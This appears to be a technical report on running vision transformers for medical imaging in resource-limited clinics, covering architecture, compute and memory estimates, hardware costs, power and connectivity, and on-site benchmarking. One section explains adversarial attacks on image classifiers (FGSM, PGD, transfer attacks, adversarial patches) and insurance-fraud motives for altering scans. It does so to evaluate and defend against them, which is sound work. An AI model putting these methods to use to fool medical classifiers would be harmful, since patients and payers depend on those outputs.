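# Model size, inference cost and robustness of vision transformers in resource-limited clinics

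## How vision transformers read medical images and how they can be fooled

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares and computing how each square relates to all the others. Researchers have trained ViTs to detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays, diabetic damage in retinal photographs, and several skin diseases. The transformer design comes from machine translation, and *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. The paper described Base, Large and Huge versions, with 86 million, 307 million and 632 million learned numbers (parameters) respectively. The larger versions were more accurate when trained on enough images.

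A small hospital may own one ordinary desktop computer. If the best model is too large to run on it, the staff must pick a smaller model or compress a large one. Either way, the model they use is not the one whose results they read about. It may be just as accurate on ordinary test images and still misread images from a new scanner or images that someone has deliberately altered, and the usual accuracy figure does not reveal either weakness.

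### One chest X-ray, step by step

Almalik, Yaqub and Nandakumar (2022), in *Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification*, trained a ViT to separate X-rays showing tuberculosis from normal ones. They used ViT-B/16, the Base model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Suppose that the software shrinks an X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels and copies its grey values into three colour channels, because the network first learned from colour photographs. For an image of height $H$ and width $W$ and patches of side $P$, the number of patches is

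$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2} = \frac{224 \times 224}{16^2} = 196.$$

Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values. A learned matrix turns them into the patch's token, a new list of numbers that is also 768 long in the Base model. The network adds a learned list of numbers to each token to mark the patch's position. It also puts a class token at the front of the sequence, bringing the total to 197 tokens.

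Attention then mixes the tokens. Shamshad, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers in Medical Imaging*, give the standard formula. Three learned matrices turn the tokens into queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, and the output is

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{D_q}}\right)V,$$

where $D_q$ is the length of a query. The product $QK^T$ compares every token with every other token. The softmax turns each row of comparisons into positive weights that add up to one, and each token becomes a weighted mix of all the values. A patch at the top of the left lung can therefore draw on the matching patch of the right lung in the very first round. A convolutional neural network (CNN), the older design for images, works on small neighbourhoods and needs many layers to connect regions that far apart. The price is the number of comparisons, here 197 × 197 = 38,809, which grows with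 the square of the number of tokens. As Shamshad and colleagues point out, this can rule out high-resolution medical images.

ViT-Base runs twelve such attention computations, or heads, side by side. A small two-layer network (an MLP) then processes each token separately. Together they form one block, which turns the tokens $z_{\ell-1}$ into $z_\ell$:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell.$$

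MSA is attention with several heads, and LN (layer normalisation) rescales the numbers in each token. Because of the two additions, each block adjusts its input tokens instead of replacing them. The Base model has twelve blocks. After the last one, a layer converts the class token into one score for "tuberculosis" and one for "normal", and the label with the higher score is the model's answer.

Apart from the division into patches, almost nothing in this design encodes the fact that an image is two-dimensional, so the network has to learn it from many examples. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained only on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs, scored a few percentage points below comparable CNNs without strong safeguards against overfitting. No clinic has a million labelled X-rays, so the normal practice is to download a model already trained on photographs and adjust it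 (fine-tune it) on a few thousand medical images. Almalik and colleagues did this with 7,000 X-rays, and their model correctly classified 96.38% of unaltered test images, a measure called clean accuracy.

### What the computer has to store and do

The memory that a model's parameters take up depends on numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each number. In 32-bit floating point (FP32), each parameter takes four bytes, so the weights of ViT-Base take up about 344 megabytes. Stored as 8-bit integers (INT8), they would take up about 86 megabytes.

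This report measures computing work in multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. One MAC counts as two floating-point operations (FLOPs). The matrix that turns patches into tokens shows why the number of MACs differs from the number of parameters. It contains 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights, but the network applies all of them to each of the 196 patches, which takes about 116 million MACs. Halving the number of patches would halve that work without changing the size of the matrix.

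Staff notice how long the model takes. Latency is the wait between giving the model one image and receiving its answer, and throughput is the number of images it finishes per hour. Improving one can worsen the other. A computer that takes two seconds per X-ray processes 1,800 an hour one at a time. If it can process a batch of eight in eight seconds, throughput doubles to 3,600 an hour, but latency rises to eight seconds for every patient in the batch.

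### Small changes that alter the answer

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. Given an original image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker looks for an altered image $x'$ for which the model $f$ gives $f(x') \neq y$, while changing no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. The size of the change that a given budget allows depends on the pixel scale. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.03 is about eight of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file, and 0.003 is less than one level. If the software rescales pixels to run from −1 to 1, the same budgets allow changes half as large.

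*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the large effect of these invisible changes to the way they add up across many inputs. A neural network computes long weighted sums. If a sum has $n$ inputs and its weights have average size $m$, an attacker who changes every input by $\varepsilon$, up or down to match the sign of its weight, shifts the total by $\varepsilon m n$. The X-ray above has 150,528 inputs. If $\varepsilon$ and the size of every weight are 0.01 (round numbers chosen for illustration), the total shifts by about 15. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.04.

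Finding the right direction for each pixel takes one calculation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L$ for its loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low score. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, how quickly the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each pixel becomes brighter or darker by exactly $\varepsilon$, except that pixels with zero gradient do not change. Training also uses gradients, but it holds the images fixed and adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss.

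One large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, takes many small ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The image after $t$ steps is $x^t$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The set $S$ contains the allowed changes, here those that move no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$, and the projection $\Pi$ returns any pixel that exceeds this limit to the nearest allowed value. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.50, with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, three upward steps bring it to 0.53. A fourth would bring it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. The attack computes a new gradient at each step, so it can change direction.

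Robust accuracy, the share of attacked test images that a model still classifies correctly, depends on the attack and its budget, so a figure reported without them is of little use. In Almalik and colleagues' tests on retinal photographs, an undefended ViT had a clean accuracy of 97.64%. FGSM at a budget of 0.03 reduced this to 16.53%, and PGD at the same budget reduced it to zero.

Two other attacks appear often in the medical literature. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoPGD, which starts with large steps, then halves them and resumes from the best image so far when progress stalls. It adjusts the step size because a badly chosen fixed step can make a model look safer than it is. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced the C&W attack,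 which searches for a small overall change that makes the model score a wrong class above the correct one, without limiting the change to any single pixel. The C&W attack cut the accuracy of Almalik and colleagues' tuberculosis model from 96.38% to 47.83%.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs the model, or a similar one, to compute a gradient. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the architecture, the weights and any defence. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has the model but does not know about the defence. Almalik and colleagues tested this case by giving the attacker their ViT and hiding the extra classifiers they had attached to it. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither the model nor knowledge of the defence, but can send in images and observe the model's outputs. The attacker can also try a transfer attack, which means training a separate model, attacking that,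 and hoping the altered images also fool the clinic's model.

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, measured how much less effective attacks are when transferred from one network to another. They trained three medical classifiers and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at a perturbation budget of 0.02, first directly and then with images computed on a second, independently trained network.

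| Task | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, chest X-ray | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Diabetic eye disease, retinal photograph | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Melanoma, skin photograph | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

Guessing would get about half of a balanced two-class test right. An accuracy of zero means the model was wrong every time. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 100%, so a rule that sends low-confidence cases to a doctor would have caught none of them.

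These were ResNet-50 CNNs, not ViTs, and the second network had the same architecture as the one it was used to attack. That gives an advantage to an attacker who supposedly knows nothing, but the scenario is plausible. Medical teams tend to fine-tune one of a few public models, and an attacker who guesses which one can download it too. A wrong guess can weaken the attack. Almalik and colleagues cite findings that adversarial images transfer poorly between CNNs and ViTs.

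Published comparisons do not always distinguish between these levels of access. Sadik, Rahman and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* that PGD reduced the accuracy of a ViT for skin disease from 94.4% to 27.6%, and that of a ResNet-50 from 94.2% to 70.0%. They conclude that ViTs are much more vulnerable. But they do not state the attack budget, and their aim was to study how attacks on the ViT transfer to CNNs. If the ResNet-50 was tested on adversarial images computed on the ViT, the gap partly reflects how well the attack transfers. The direct attack in the table above reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to 0%.

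A high robustness score can also mean that the attack did not work properly. FGSM and PGD follow the gradient, so they fail when it is zero, random or misleading, even though images that would fool the model still exist within the perturbation budget. This is called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference that claimed white-box robustness and found that seven relied on masking. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

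Masking need not be deliberate. Croce and Hein describe a model whose output scores were so extreme that the computed gradient was exactly zero for nearly every pixel. Dividing all the scores by a constant changes none of the model's decisions, yet it was enough to make PGD work again. Rounding has a similar effect, since a rounded number does not respond to a tiny change in its input, and for that reason a model compressed to 8-bit integers can look tougher than the original without being so. Athalye and colleagues list symptoms that should make a reader suspicious:

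- one-step attacks succeed more often than many-step attacks;
- black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks;
- a larger budget does not help the attacker, or an unlimited one still leaves some images correctly classified;
- random search finds adversarial images where the gradient attack found none.

### Changes that nobody intended

Patient movement can blur an image, a new scanner has its own noise and contrast, and a pathology laboratory may stain its tissue slides slightly darker than the laboratory that supplied the training images. These changes can shift pixels by far more than 0.03, but they are not chosen to raise the model's loss. An adversarial pattern is chosen for that purpose and has almost no chance of arising by accident.

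A model that resists ordinary image changes may not resist deliberate attacks, and vice versa. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits on images with random noise and then attacked it with FGSM. It misclassified 86.2% of the attacked images, compared with 89.4% for a network without the noise training. Training on FGSM images reduced the error to 17.9%. Athalye and colleagues note that protection against attacks that cap the change to each pixel helps only to a limited degree when the size of a change is measured differently. A clinic therefore needs separate test results for attacks and for the ordinary changes it expects.

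In practice, deliberate attacks can overlap with ordinary variation between images. Rotating a photograph to a particular angle is enough to fool some networks, and a dermatologist may happen to hold the camera at that angle.

### Who would attack a clinic's model

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a policy article in *Science* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), is the standard account of why someone would attack a medical model, and the motives it describes are mostly financial. Killing a patient by altering a scan is not a serious worry, because, as Finlayson told Axios in *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), "There's way more effective ways to kill a person." If an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only when a classifier calls it malignant, a dishonest practice could alter the photographs it submits. It would choose borderline cases, where a human reviewer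 could not confidently say that the answer was wrong. An insurer could do the reverse, adding noise to mildly positive retinal images so that fewer patients qualify for surgery. A drug company whose trial depends on a model's measurements could alter the scans taken after treatment.

Finlayson and colleagues wrote in March 2019 that nobody had yet found such an attack in health care, a statement that is now more than seven years old. As evidence of a motive, they pointed to billing, where some providers already choose codes to get past automated checks. They put the cost of billing fraud at $250 billion.

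These people only need to alter the image before it reaches the model, not break into the computer that runs the model. The practice and the drug company produce the images themselves. Anyone else would have to reach the files in storage or on their way across a network, and Almalik and colleagues argue that telemedicine and remote reading services have created more ways to do this. As a defense that needs almost no computing power, Finlayson and colleagues propose computing a digital fingerprint (a hash) of each image when it is captured, storing it safely, and checking it against the file that reaches the model.

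The fingerprint cannot reveal tampering that happens before it is taken. In their 2018 experiments, Finlayson and colleagues also built adversarial patches, small printed-looking patterns that work on any image. The patch reduced accuracy on chest X-rays to zero when they computed it on the model itself and to 9.7% when they computed it on another network. An ordinary image fragment of the same size left accuracy at 92.1%. They suggest that someone could fix such a patch to the lens of a retinal camera, and the fingerprint would still match.

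When a clinic takes its own X-rays and runs its own model for its own doctors, few outsiders have both a motive to fool the model and the access to do it. The risk grows once the clinic accepts images from elsewhere or an insurer starts to rely on the model's answers.

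## Working out what the clinic's hardware can run

A clinic can run a model on its own computer or send its images to a rented one. It should first take an inventory of the site to work out which option to choose and how large a model it can use.

| Item | What to write down | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Model name and number of cores | Speed, if there is no accelerator |
| Memory | Total, and how much is free on a normal working day | Largest model that fits |
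| Accelerator | Type, its own memory, software that supports it | Whether a slide takes hours or minutes |
| Power supply | Outages per day, their length, voltage, backup | Whether long jobs finish |
| Internet link | Upload speed at the busiest hour, price of data, days without service | Whether the cloud is an option |
| Images per day | X-rays, photographs and pathology slides, counted separately | Throughput |
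| Acceptable wait | Seconds, an hour, or by the next morning | Latency |
| Maintenance | Who installs updates and replaces broken parts | How complicated the system can be |

An accelerator is a chip that does many multiplications at once, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Most clinics will probably write "none" in that row. *Stroke Lesion Segmentation in Clinical Workflows* (2025) describes a tool that switches to the ordinary processor (CPU) when it finds no suitable GPU, because most clinical workstations lack one. *GaNDLF*, which presents an open-source toolkit for training medical models, also reports this lack of GPUs and adds that clinics in developing regions have even fewer computing resources.

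### Electricity, internet and upkeep

Vinci, Kwong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable electricity to advance quality health care in low-resource settings*, estimate that 433 million people in poorer countries depend on health facilities with no electricity at all. Another 478 million depend on facilities where the supply is unreliable. In sub-Saharan Africa only about half of hospitals can count on their power. The same authors collected measurements from three countries:

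| | Nigeria (93 facilities) | DR Congo (25) | Kenya (210) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage within 10% of nominal | 27.0% | 73.9% | 87.0% |
| Outages per day (mean) | 2.05 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Length of an outage (median) | 6.0 min | 13.1 min | 1.2 min |

A small battery can cover most of these outages. A device that draws 25 watts needs about 5.5 watt-hours to get through the median outage in the Congolese facilities. A quarter of the outages there lasted longer than 81 minutes, and running the device for 81 minutes would take about 34 watt-hours. Poor voltage is a harder problem because it damages equipment. Vinci and colleagues report that 40–70% of medical devices in low- and middle-income countries are broken, unused or unfit for purpose, and name low-quality electricity as one of the main causes of failure. The budget should include a voltage stabiliser as well as the computer, especially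 in Nigeria.

Grid outages vary widely around the average. *Barriers, facilitators and strategies for implementing on-site hospital solar power* cites outages of between 50 and 4,600 hours a year in low- and middle-income countries, and the upper figure is more than half the year. Backup power is also patchy. Five of the 12 Kenyan facilities in *Assessing the feasibility of solar-powered digital health infrastructure* had no working backup source.

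Health facilities in some surveyed areas are less likely to have internet access than electricity. *Health commodities logistics management information system performance at public health facilities* reports that 96.1% of the facilities surveyed in Ethiopia's Amhara region had power on the day of the visit and 42.2% had internet. *Capacity and site readiness for hypertension control program implementation in Nigeria* reports that 46% of 50 primary health centres had a working computer. Among the centres that answered the question about internet or email, 43% had access. *Challenges to fracture service availability and readiness* reports that 61% of the facilities surveyed in The Gambia had reliable electricity and 38% had a computer with internet access. These surveys include many small health centres without an X-ray machine, so a hospital with an imaging department is probably better equipped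 than the figures suggest.

A connection can also stop working and stay that way. UNICEF's *The Gambia puts its health facilities on the map* (2026) describes a health centre at Farato that used to register births online but no longer has a working connection.

The last row of the inventory may be the hardest to fill in. *Health professionals' readiness for and factors influencing electronic medical record systems implementation* reports a survey of 384 staff at public hospitals in southern Ethiopia. While 96.1% said their hospital had a standby generator, only 5.5% said it had IT support staff. A hospital without IT support staff may benefit more from an identical spare device with the software already installed than from a faster device.

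### On site or in the cloud

Inference means running a trained model on new images. In cloud inference, the clinic sends each image over the internet to a rented computer, which returns the result. The rented computer can be large enough to run the full model, so the clinic avoids compressing the model and any effect that has on robustness. But the clinic can't use the service when its internet connection is down.

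The upload speed a clinic needs depends on the images it sends. At 5 megabits per second, a 10-megabyte X-ray takes 16 seconds to upload. If a local computer first shrinks the X-ray to 224 by 224 grey pixels, the file is about 50 kilobytes and uploads in less than a tenth of a second. A pathology slide cut into 10,000 colour tiles of the same size comes to 1.5 gigabytes before compression, which takes 40 minutes to upload. A modest connection can therefore be fast enough for reading X-rays in the cloud but too slow for pathology slides.

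Nguyen and Hy (2026) argue in *Efficient Deep Learning for Medical Imaging* for keeping inference on site. One reason is that a delay of a few hundred milliseconds can matter in robot-assisted surgery or bedside ultrasound, and no internet connection can guarantee a shorter one. Such a delay matters little for a chest X-ray that a doctor will read within the hour. Their privacy argument applies more widely. Software can reconstruct a face from an MRI scan of the head, and they cite studies that re-identified up to 83% of participants this way. They add that sending raw images to central servers is increasingly seen as incompatible with the main European and American privacy laws (GDPR and HIPAA). This overstates the legal obstacle, since both laws let a hospital use an outside company under a suitable contract. But a small clinic may have nobody who can negotiate that contract or check that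 the company complies.

Running inference on site also gives outsiders less chance to alter images in transit. However, it puts the model's weights on a clinic machine, and someone could steal the machine or copy the weights for a white-box or gray-box attack.

### What a small computer costs in 2026

Small computers have become much more expensive this year because memory prices have risen. Raspberry Pi, which makes single-board computers about the size of a bank card, reported in April 2026 that the memory chips in its recent models cost seven times as much as a year earlier. The Raspberry Pi prices in the table are the February prices from OMG! Ubuntu's *Raspberry Pi annouce more price rises* (2026) plus the company's April increases. The other three devices are NVIDIA's Jetson kits, which are small boards with a built-in GPU, and their prices come from JetsonHacks' *August 2026 Newsletter*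 (2026).

| Device | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5, 4 GB | $85 | $110 |
| Raspberry Pi 5, 8 GB | $125 | $175 |
| Raspberry Pi 5, 16 GB | $205 | $305 |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | $249 | $399 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | $1,999 | $3,499 |
| Jetson AGX Thor | $3,499 | $5,499 |

Raspberry Pi advises customers to buy no more memory than they need, and a smaller model saves money by needing less. A clinic that can wait might prefer the Jetson Orin Nano 2, which NVIDIA announced in August and expects to sell in the first half of 2027. JetsonHacks puts its inference performance at roughly twice that of the current Nano. CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* (2026) lists the TX2 NX, TX2i, AGX Xavier and Xavier NX among the modules that NVIDIA is withdrawing early, so a clinic that copies its equipment from an older research paper may be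 unable to replace it.

NVIDIA's *Jetson Orin Nano Super Developer Kit* page lists a power draw of 7 to 25 watts for the cheapest Jetson. At 25 watts day and night, it uses 219 kilowatt-hours a year, or 0.6 a day, a small addition even for a primary health centre that needs less than 20 a day. If electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the device lasts four years, and the clinic reads 6,000 images a year, power costs about $44 a year and the device about $100, or roughly 2.4 cents per image in total. Repairs and a technician's time are extra and could easily exceed both.

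The price of a cloud service must include the connection to be comparable with that figure. *Affordability of ICT services* (2025), from the UN agency ITU, puts the median price of a basic mobile data package at 1.4% of average income worldwide. ITU's *Connecting the world and beyond* reports that mobile data remains unaffordable in about 60% of low- and middle-income countries. If the clinic already pays for a good connection for other reasons, the cloud may well be cheaper at low volumes.

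### Counting parameters and operations

Two short formulas give the approximate size and workload of any standard ViT from its width $D$ (how many numbers make up a token), the number of blocks $L$, and the number of tokens $N$.

Take one block. Attention has three matrices, for queries, keys and values, and a fourth that combines the outputs of the heads. Each has $D$ rows and $D$ columns, so the four hold $4D^2$ weights. Splitting the work among several heads does not change this total, because each head handles only its share of the $D$ numbers. The MLP that follows widens each token from $D$ to $4D$ numbers and then narrows it again, which takes two matrices of $4D^2$ weights each. A block therefore has $4D^2 + 8D^2 = 12D^2$ weights, and the whole model has

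$$\text{parameters} \approx 12LD^2.$$

For ViT-Base, with $D = 768$ and $L = 12$, this comes to 84.9 million parameters, compared with the published figure of 86 million. The difference comes from small parts that the formula leaves out, such as the matrix that turns patches into tokens and the final classification layer.

For the workload, every token passes through every one of those weights, and each weight costs one MAC per token. That makes $12ND^2$ MACs per block. Attention also compares every token with every other, and each of the $N^2$ comparisons multiplies $D$ pairs of numbers. Mixing the values costs another $N^2D$. In total,

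$$\text{MACs} \approx L\,(12ND^2 + 2N^2D).$$

Amangeldi, Taigonyrov and colleagues (2025), in *CNN and ViT Efficiency Study on Tiny ImageNet and DermaMNIST Datasets*, list the widths and depths of the common versions. Putting them into the formulas, with 16-pixel patches, gives these values:

| Model | $D$ | $L$ | Parameters | MACs at 224 pixels | MACs at 448 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 192 | 12 | 5.3 million | 1.2 billion | 7.0 billion |
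| ViT-Small | 384 | 12 | 21 million | 4.5 billion | 22.3 billion |
| ViT-Base | 768 | 12 | 85 million | 17.4 billion | 78.0 billion |
| ViT-Large | 1,024 | 24 | 302 million | 61.4 billion | 267.4 billion |

Doubling the width from Small to Base roughly quadruples both parameters and MACs. Doubling the image's height and width raises the number of tokens from 197 to 785 without changing the weights in the blocks. The first term of the workload then grows fourfold, and the second, which counts comparisons between tokens, grows almost sixteenfold. For ViT-Base at 224 pixels, the second term is only 4% of the work, so the total grows about 4.5 times. ViT-Tiny's total grows 5.7 times because its tokens are narrower, which makes the comparisons a larger share of its work.

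The two terms are equal when $N = 6D$. For ViT-Base that means 4,608 tokens, or an image about 1,090 pixels on each side. Beyond that size, comparing tokens takes more computation than everything else in the blocks combined. This is one reason pathology software cuts a slide into tiles instead of giving the network the whole image.

Higher resolution also uses more working memory. If the software stores the full table of comparisons for all 12 heads of a ViT-Base block in FP32, the table takes 1.9 megabytes for a 224-pixel image and 30 megabytes for a 448-pixel image. A batch of 32 of the larger images uses nearly a gigabyte for these tables alone.

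### From operations to minutes

The running time is the number of FLOPs per image (twice the MACs) multiplied by the number of images and divided by the computer's speed. This example assumes that the clinic's machine sustains 100 billion FLOPs per second and that a pathology slide yields 10,000 tiles. Both numbers were chosen to make the arithmetic easy to scale.

| Model | One image | One slide of 10,000 tiles | Ten slides |
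|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 0.09 s | 15 min | 2.5 h |
| ViT-Base | 0.35 s | 58 min | 9.7 h |
| ViT-Large | 1.2 s | 3.4 h | 34 h |

At this speed, a clinic that reads 60 chest X-rays a day could use even ViT-Large, which would process them all in little more than a minute. Its weights take up 1.2 gigabytes in FP32, so they fit in most desktop computers. Such a clinic may not need to compress the model, and it should check this before accepting the side effects of compression.

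If a pathology laboratory handles ten slides a day, ViT-Small would process them in an afternoon and ViT-Base overnight. ViT-Large would take more than a day, so the backlog would keep growing. This makes small pathology models trained to imitate large ones attractive.

Power outages can also interrupt long jobs. If outages come at random times at the Nigerian average of 2.05 a day, a 3.4-hour job has about a 25% chance of being interrupted, compared with about 2% for a 15-minute job. If the clinic has no battery, the software should save its results every few hundred tiles so that it doesn't have to start over after an outage.

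### Why the real time can be very different

Measured speeds fall on both sides of the assumed one. *Toward reliable computer-aided brain tumor diagnosis* reports a small CNN that needs 0.88 billion FLOPs per image and processes 23.7 images a second on a CPU. That is about 21 billion FLOPs per second, a fifth of the assumed speed, and at that rate ViT-Base would need more than four and a half hours for the slide. *CMAP-Fusion* reports a CPU time of 48.9 milliseconds for a model built on ViT-B/16. If its images were 224 pixels wide, the CPU ran at about 700 billion FLOPs per second and would finish the slide in eight minutes. The processors and networks differ, so neither figure can be used to correct the other. With speeds this far apart, the estimate can rule out a model that is far too slow but can't confirm that a borderline one is fast enough.

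Part of the gap comes from moving data, because the processor has to fetch the weights from memory before it can use them. NVIDIA's *Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit Gets a “Super” Boost* lists the Jetson's memory bandwidth as 102 gigabytes per second and its peak speed as 67 trillion operations per second (TOPS), a figure that manufacturers usually quote for 8-bit integers. Reading ViT-Base's 86 megabytes of INT8 weights takes at least 0.84 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one image would take 0.52 milliseconds at the advertised peak. The processor would therefore spend part of its time waiting for weights, and a faster processor with the same memory would wait longer.

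Nguyen and Hy note that, for small models in general, a design with fewer FLOPs can run more slowly if it scatters its reads across memory. Their review uses MAC to mean memory access cost, which is different from the multiply-accumulate operations counted here.

Batching spreads the time spent fetching weights over several images. In *CMAP-Fusion*'s CPU measurements, the model based on ViT-B/16 took 826.5 milliseconds to process a batch of 32. Throughput rose from about 20 images a second to about 39, but results took 17 times as long to arrive. Some papers don't clearly separate throughput from latency. The brain-tumour paper reports a median "per-image latency" of 42.2 milliseconds for batches of 16, calculated by dividing one second by 23.7 images. At that rate, a batch takes about 0.68 seconds, and no results are available until it finishes.

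An accelerator may also lack support for one of the model's operations. The software then sends that step to the CPU and brings the result back, and the copying can take longer than the step itself. Even supported operations can be poorly suited to the hardware. Nguyen and Hy describe how MobileViT, which combines a CNN and a transformer, runs slower on phone chips because it repeatedly rearranges its data between the two formats. For such reasons, Saha and Xu (2025) warn in *Vision Transformers on the Edge* that compression alone often fails to make a ViT fast enough for real-time use on small devices.

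A processor slows down when it gets too hot, so a small board in an unventilated cupboard may become slower after the first few slides.

Finally, the model is only one part of the job. Software has to open the file, cut or resize the image, and save the result. If these steps run one after another and the model accounts for a fraction $p$ of the time, making the model $s$ times faster speeds up the whole job by

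$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

*Code-free development and deployment of deep segmentation models for digital pathology* (2021) reports a slide that took about 76 seconds on a laptop CPU, with 94.3% of the time per tile spent in the network. Eliminating the network's time entirely would make the job only about 17 times faster. Switching to TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for its GPUs, made it 13.7 times faster, close to that limit. The slide had only about 530 tiles, calculated from the timings, and 10,000 tiles would take 24 minutes on the same CPU.

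When the steps overlap, the slowest one limits the overall speed. *FastPathology* (2020) presents slide-reading software that prepares the next tiles while the network processes earlier ones. On one GPU, a change of software cut the network's time per tile from 3.4 to 1.0 milliseconds, but the time for the whole slide only fell from 129.7 to 129.4 seconds. Preparing each tile took 6.6 milliseconds, which was already longer than the network took to process it, so a smaller model would not have helped either.

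### Making the same model run faster

Before replacing a model with a smaller one, a clinic can try a different runtime, the program that executes the trained network. Researchers usually train models in PyTorch, which has to support every kind of experiment. Runtimes such as ONNX Runtime and Intel's OpenVINO only execute finished models, and they merge neighbouring operations so that the processor reads and writes memory less often. *GaNDLF* automatically produces an OpenVINO version of every model it trains.

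*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* reports how much speed and memory were gained by optimising a network that outlines brain tumours. The researchers chose a single network over an ensemble so that hospitals with weak computers could use it. They then merged operations and converted the network to 8-bit integers layer by layer while checking accuracy. The optimised network ran 4.48 times faster on average, though the speedup varied by machine, and needed 2.29 times less memory. The weights shrank fourfold, but total memory use fell by less because a running model also stores intermediate results. The network was a CNN, so a ViT may gain more or less.

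Of the two steps in that study, merging operations is less risky because it leaves the model's numbers almost unchanged. Converting those numbers to 8 bits rounds them, so the clinic has to test the converted model as a new one.

The developers of StrokeSeg, the stroke tool mentioned earlier, adapted it to run on ordinary computers and tested it on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and no separate GPU. Moving it from PyTorch to ONNX Runtime made the package much smaller while preserving accuracy, and using 16-bit numbers halved the storage for its weights. After these changes, the slowest step was brain extraction, which removes the skull and other tissue from the scan before analysis. The developers therefore saved each extracted brain for reuse and let users load scans that another program had already prepared.

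### Measuring on the clinic's own machine

Timings from other hardware are a poor substitute for testing a model on the clinic's own computer. Amangeldi and colleagues recommend models for smartphones and drones but timed them on cloud GPUs. They also rank models by dividing accuracy by the sum of inference time and parameter count. That sum is meaningless because it adds milliseconds to a number of parameters, and the ranking can change if parameters are counted in thousands instead of millions.

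A useful test takes an afternoon and needs a stopwatch function in the software, the operating system's memory monitor and a plug-in power meter.

1. Install the exact model file and runtime that the clinic intends to use, and leave the usual office programs open.
2. Run about 20 images and discard their times. These warm-up runs are slow because the software is still loading weights and reserving memory.
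3. Time several hundred images one by one, from the arrival of the file to the appearance of the answer. Time the network separately as well, to see which step is slow. With a GPU, the program must wait for the GPU to finish before it stops the clock, or it will record only how long it took to hand over the work.
4. Write down the median, the time that 95% of images stay under, and the slowest time.
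5. Repeat with the batch size the clinic plans to use, then run the model continuously for an hour in the warmest room where the machine might stand.
6. Record the highest memory use of the whole process during these runs, with GPU memory listed separately if the GPU has its own.
7. Read the power meter while the machine is idle and while it works.

A clinic cannot tell from the median or mean time how long its slowest images take. If 95 of 100 images take 0.4 seconds and the other five take 6 seconds, the median is 0.4 seconds and the mean is 0.68. When patients are waiting in the room, the clinic should compare the slow cases with the wait it wrote in its inventory. For slides that run overnight, the total time is enough.

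A device can have a fast enough processor but too little memory for a pipeline's peak use. The GPU version of the pathology pipeline that processed a slide in a few seconds needed about 2.1 gigabytes of GPU memory and 4.2 gigabytes of main memory. A board with 4 gigabytes in total could not have run it, however small the model's weights were.

The energy per image in joules is the average power in watts multiplied by the running time in seconds, divided by the number of images. A 25-watt device that needed 58 minutes for a 10,000-tile slide would use 8.7 joules per tile and 24 watt-hours per slide. A clinic on solar power can subtract the idle reading to see how much energy each slide adds, but it needs a battery sized for the full reading, because the battery also has to supply the idle power.

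## Choosing an architecture and size, and whether smaller models are easier to fool

A clinic can usually choose among several models that its computer can run: a narrower version of the plain ViT, a redesigned transformer that does less work per image, or a small CNN. Speed and clean accuracy are fairly easy to compare, but resistance to attack is harder to compare because the published results conflict. One medical study found that the simplest network resisted attacks best, while a larger study of ordinary photographs found that bigger models were more robust.

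### How compact designs save work

The simplest way to shrink a ViT is to shorten the vectors that represent its tokens, which is the main difference between ViT-Base and ViT-Small. The DeiT models that appear in many comparisons have the same dimensions as ViT-Tiny, ViT-Small and ViT-Base but were trained with a recipe designed for smaller image datasets.

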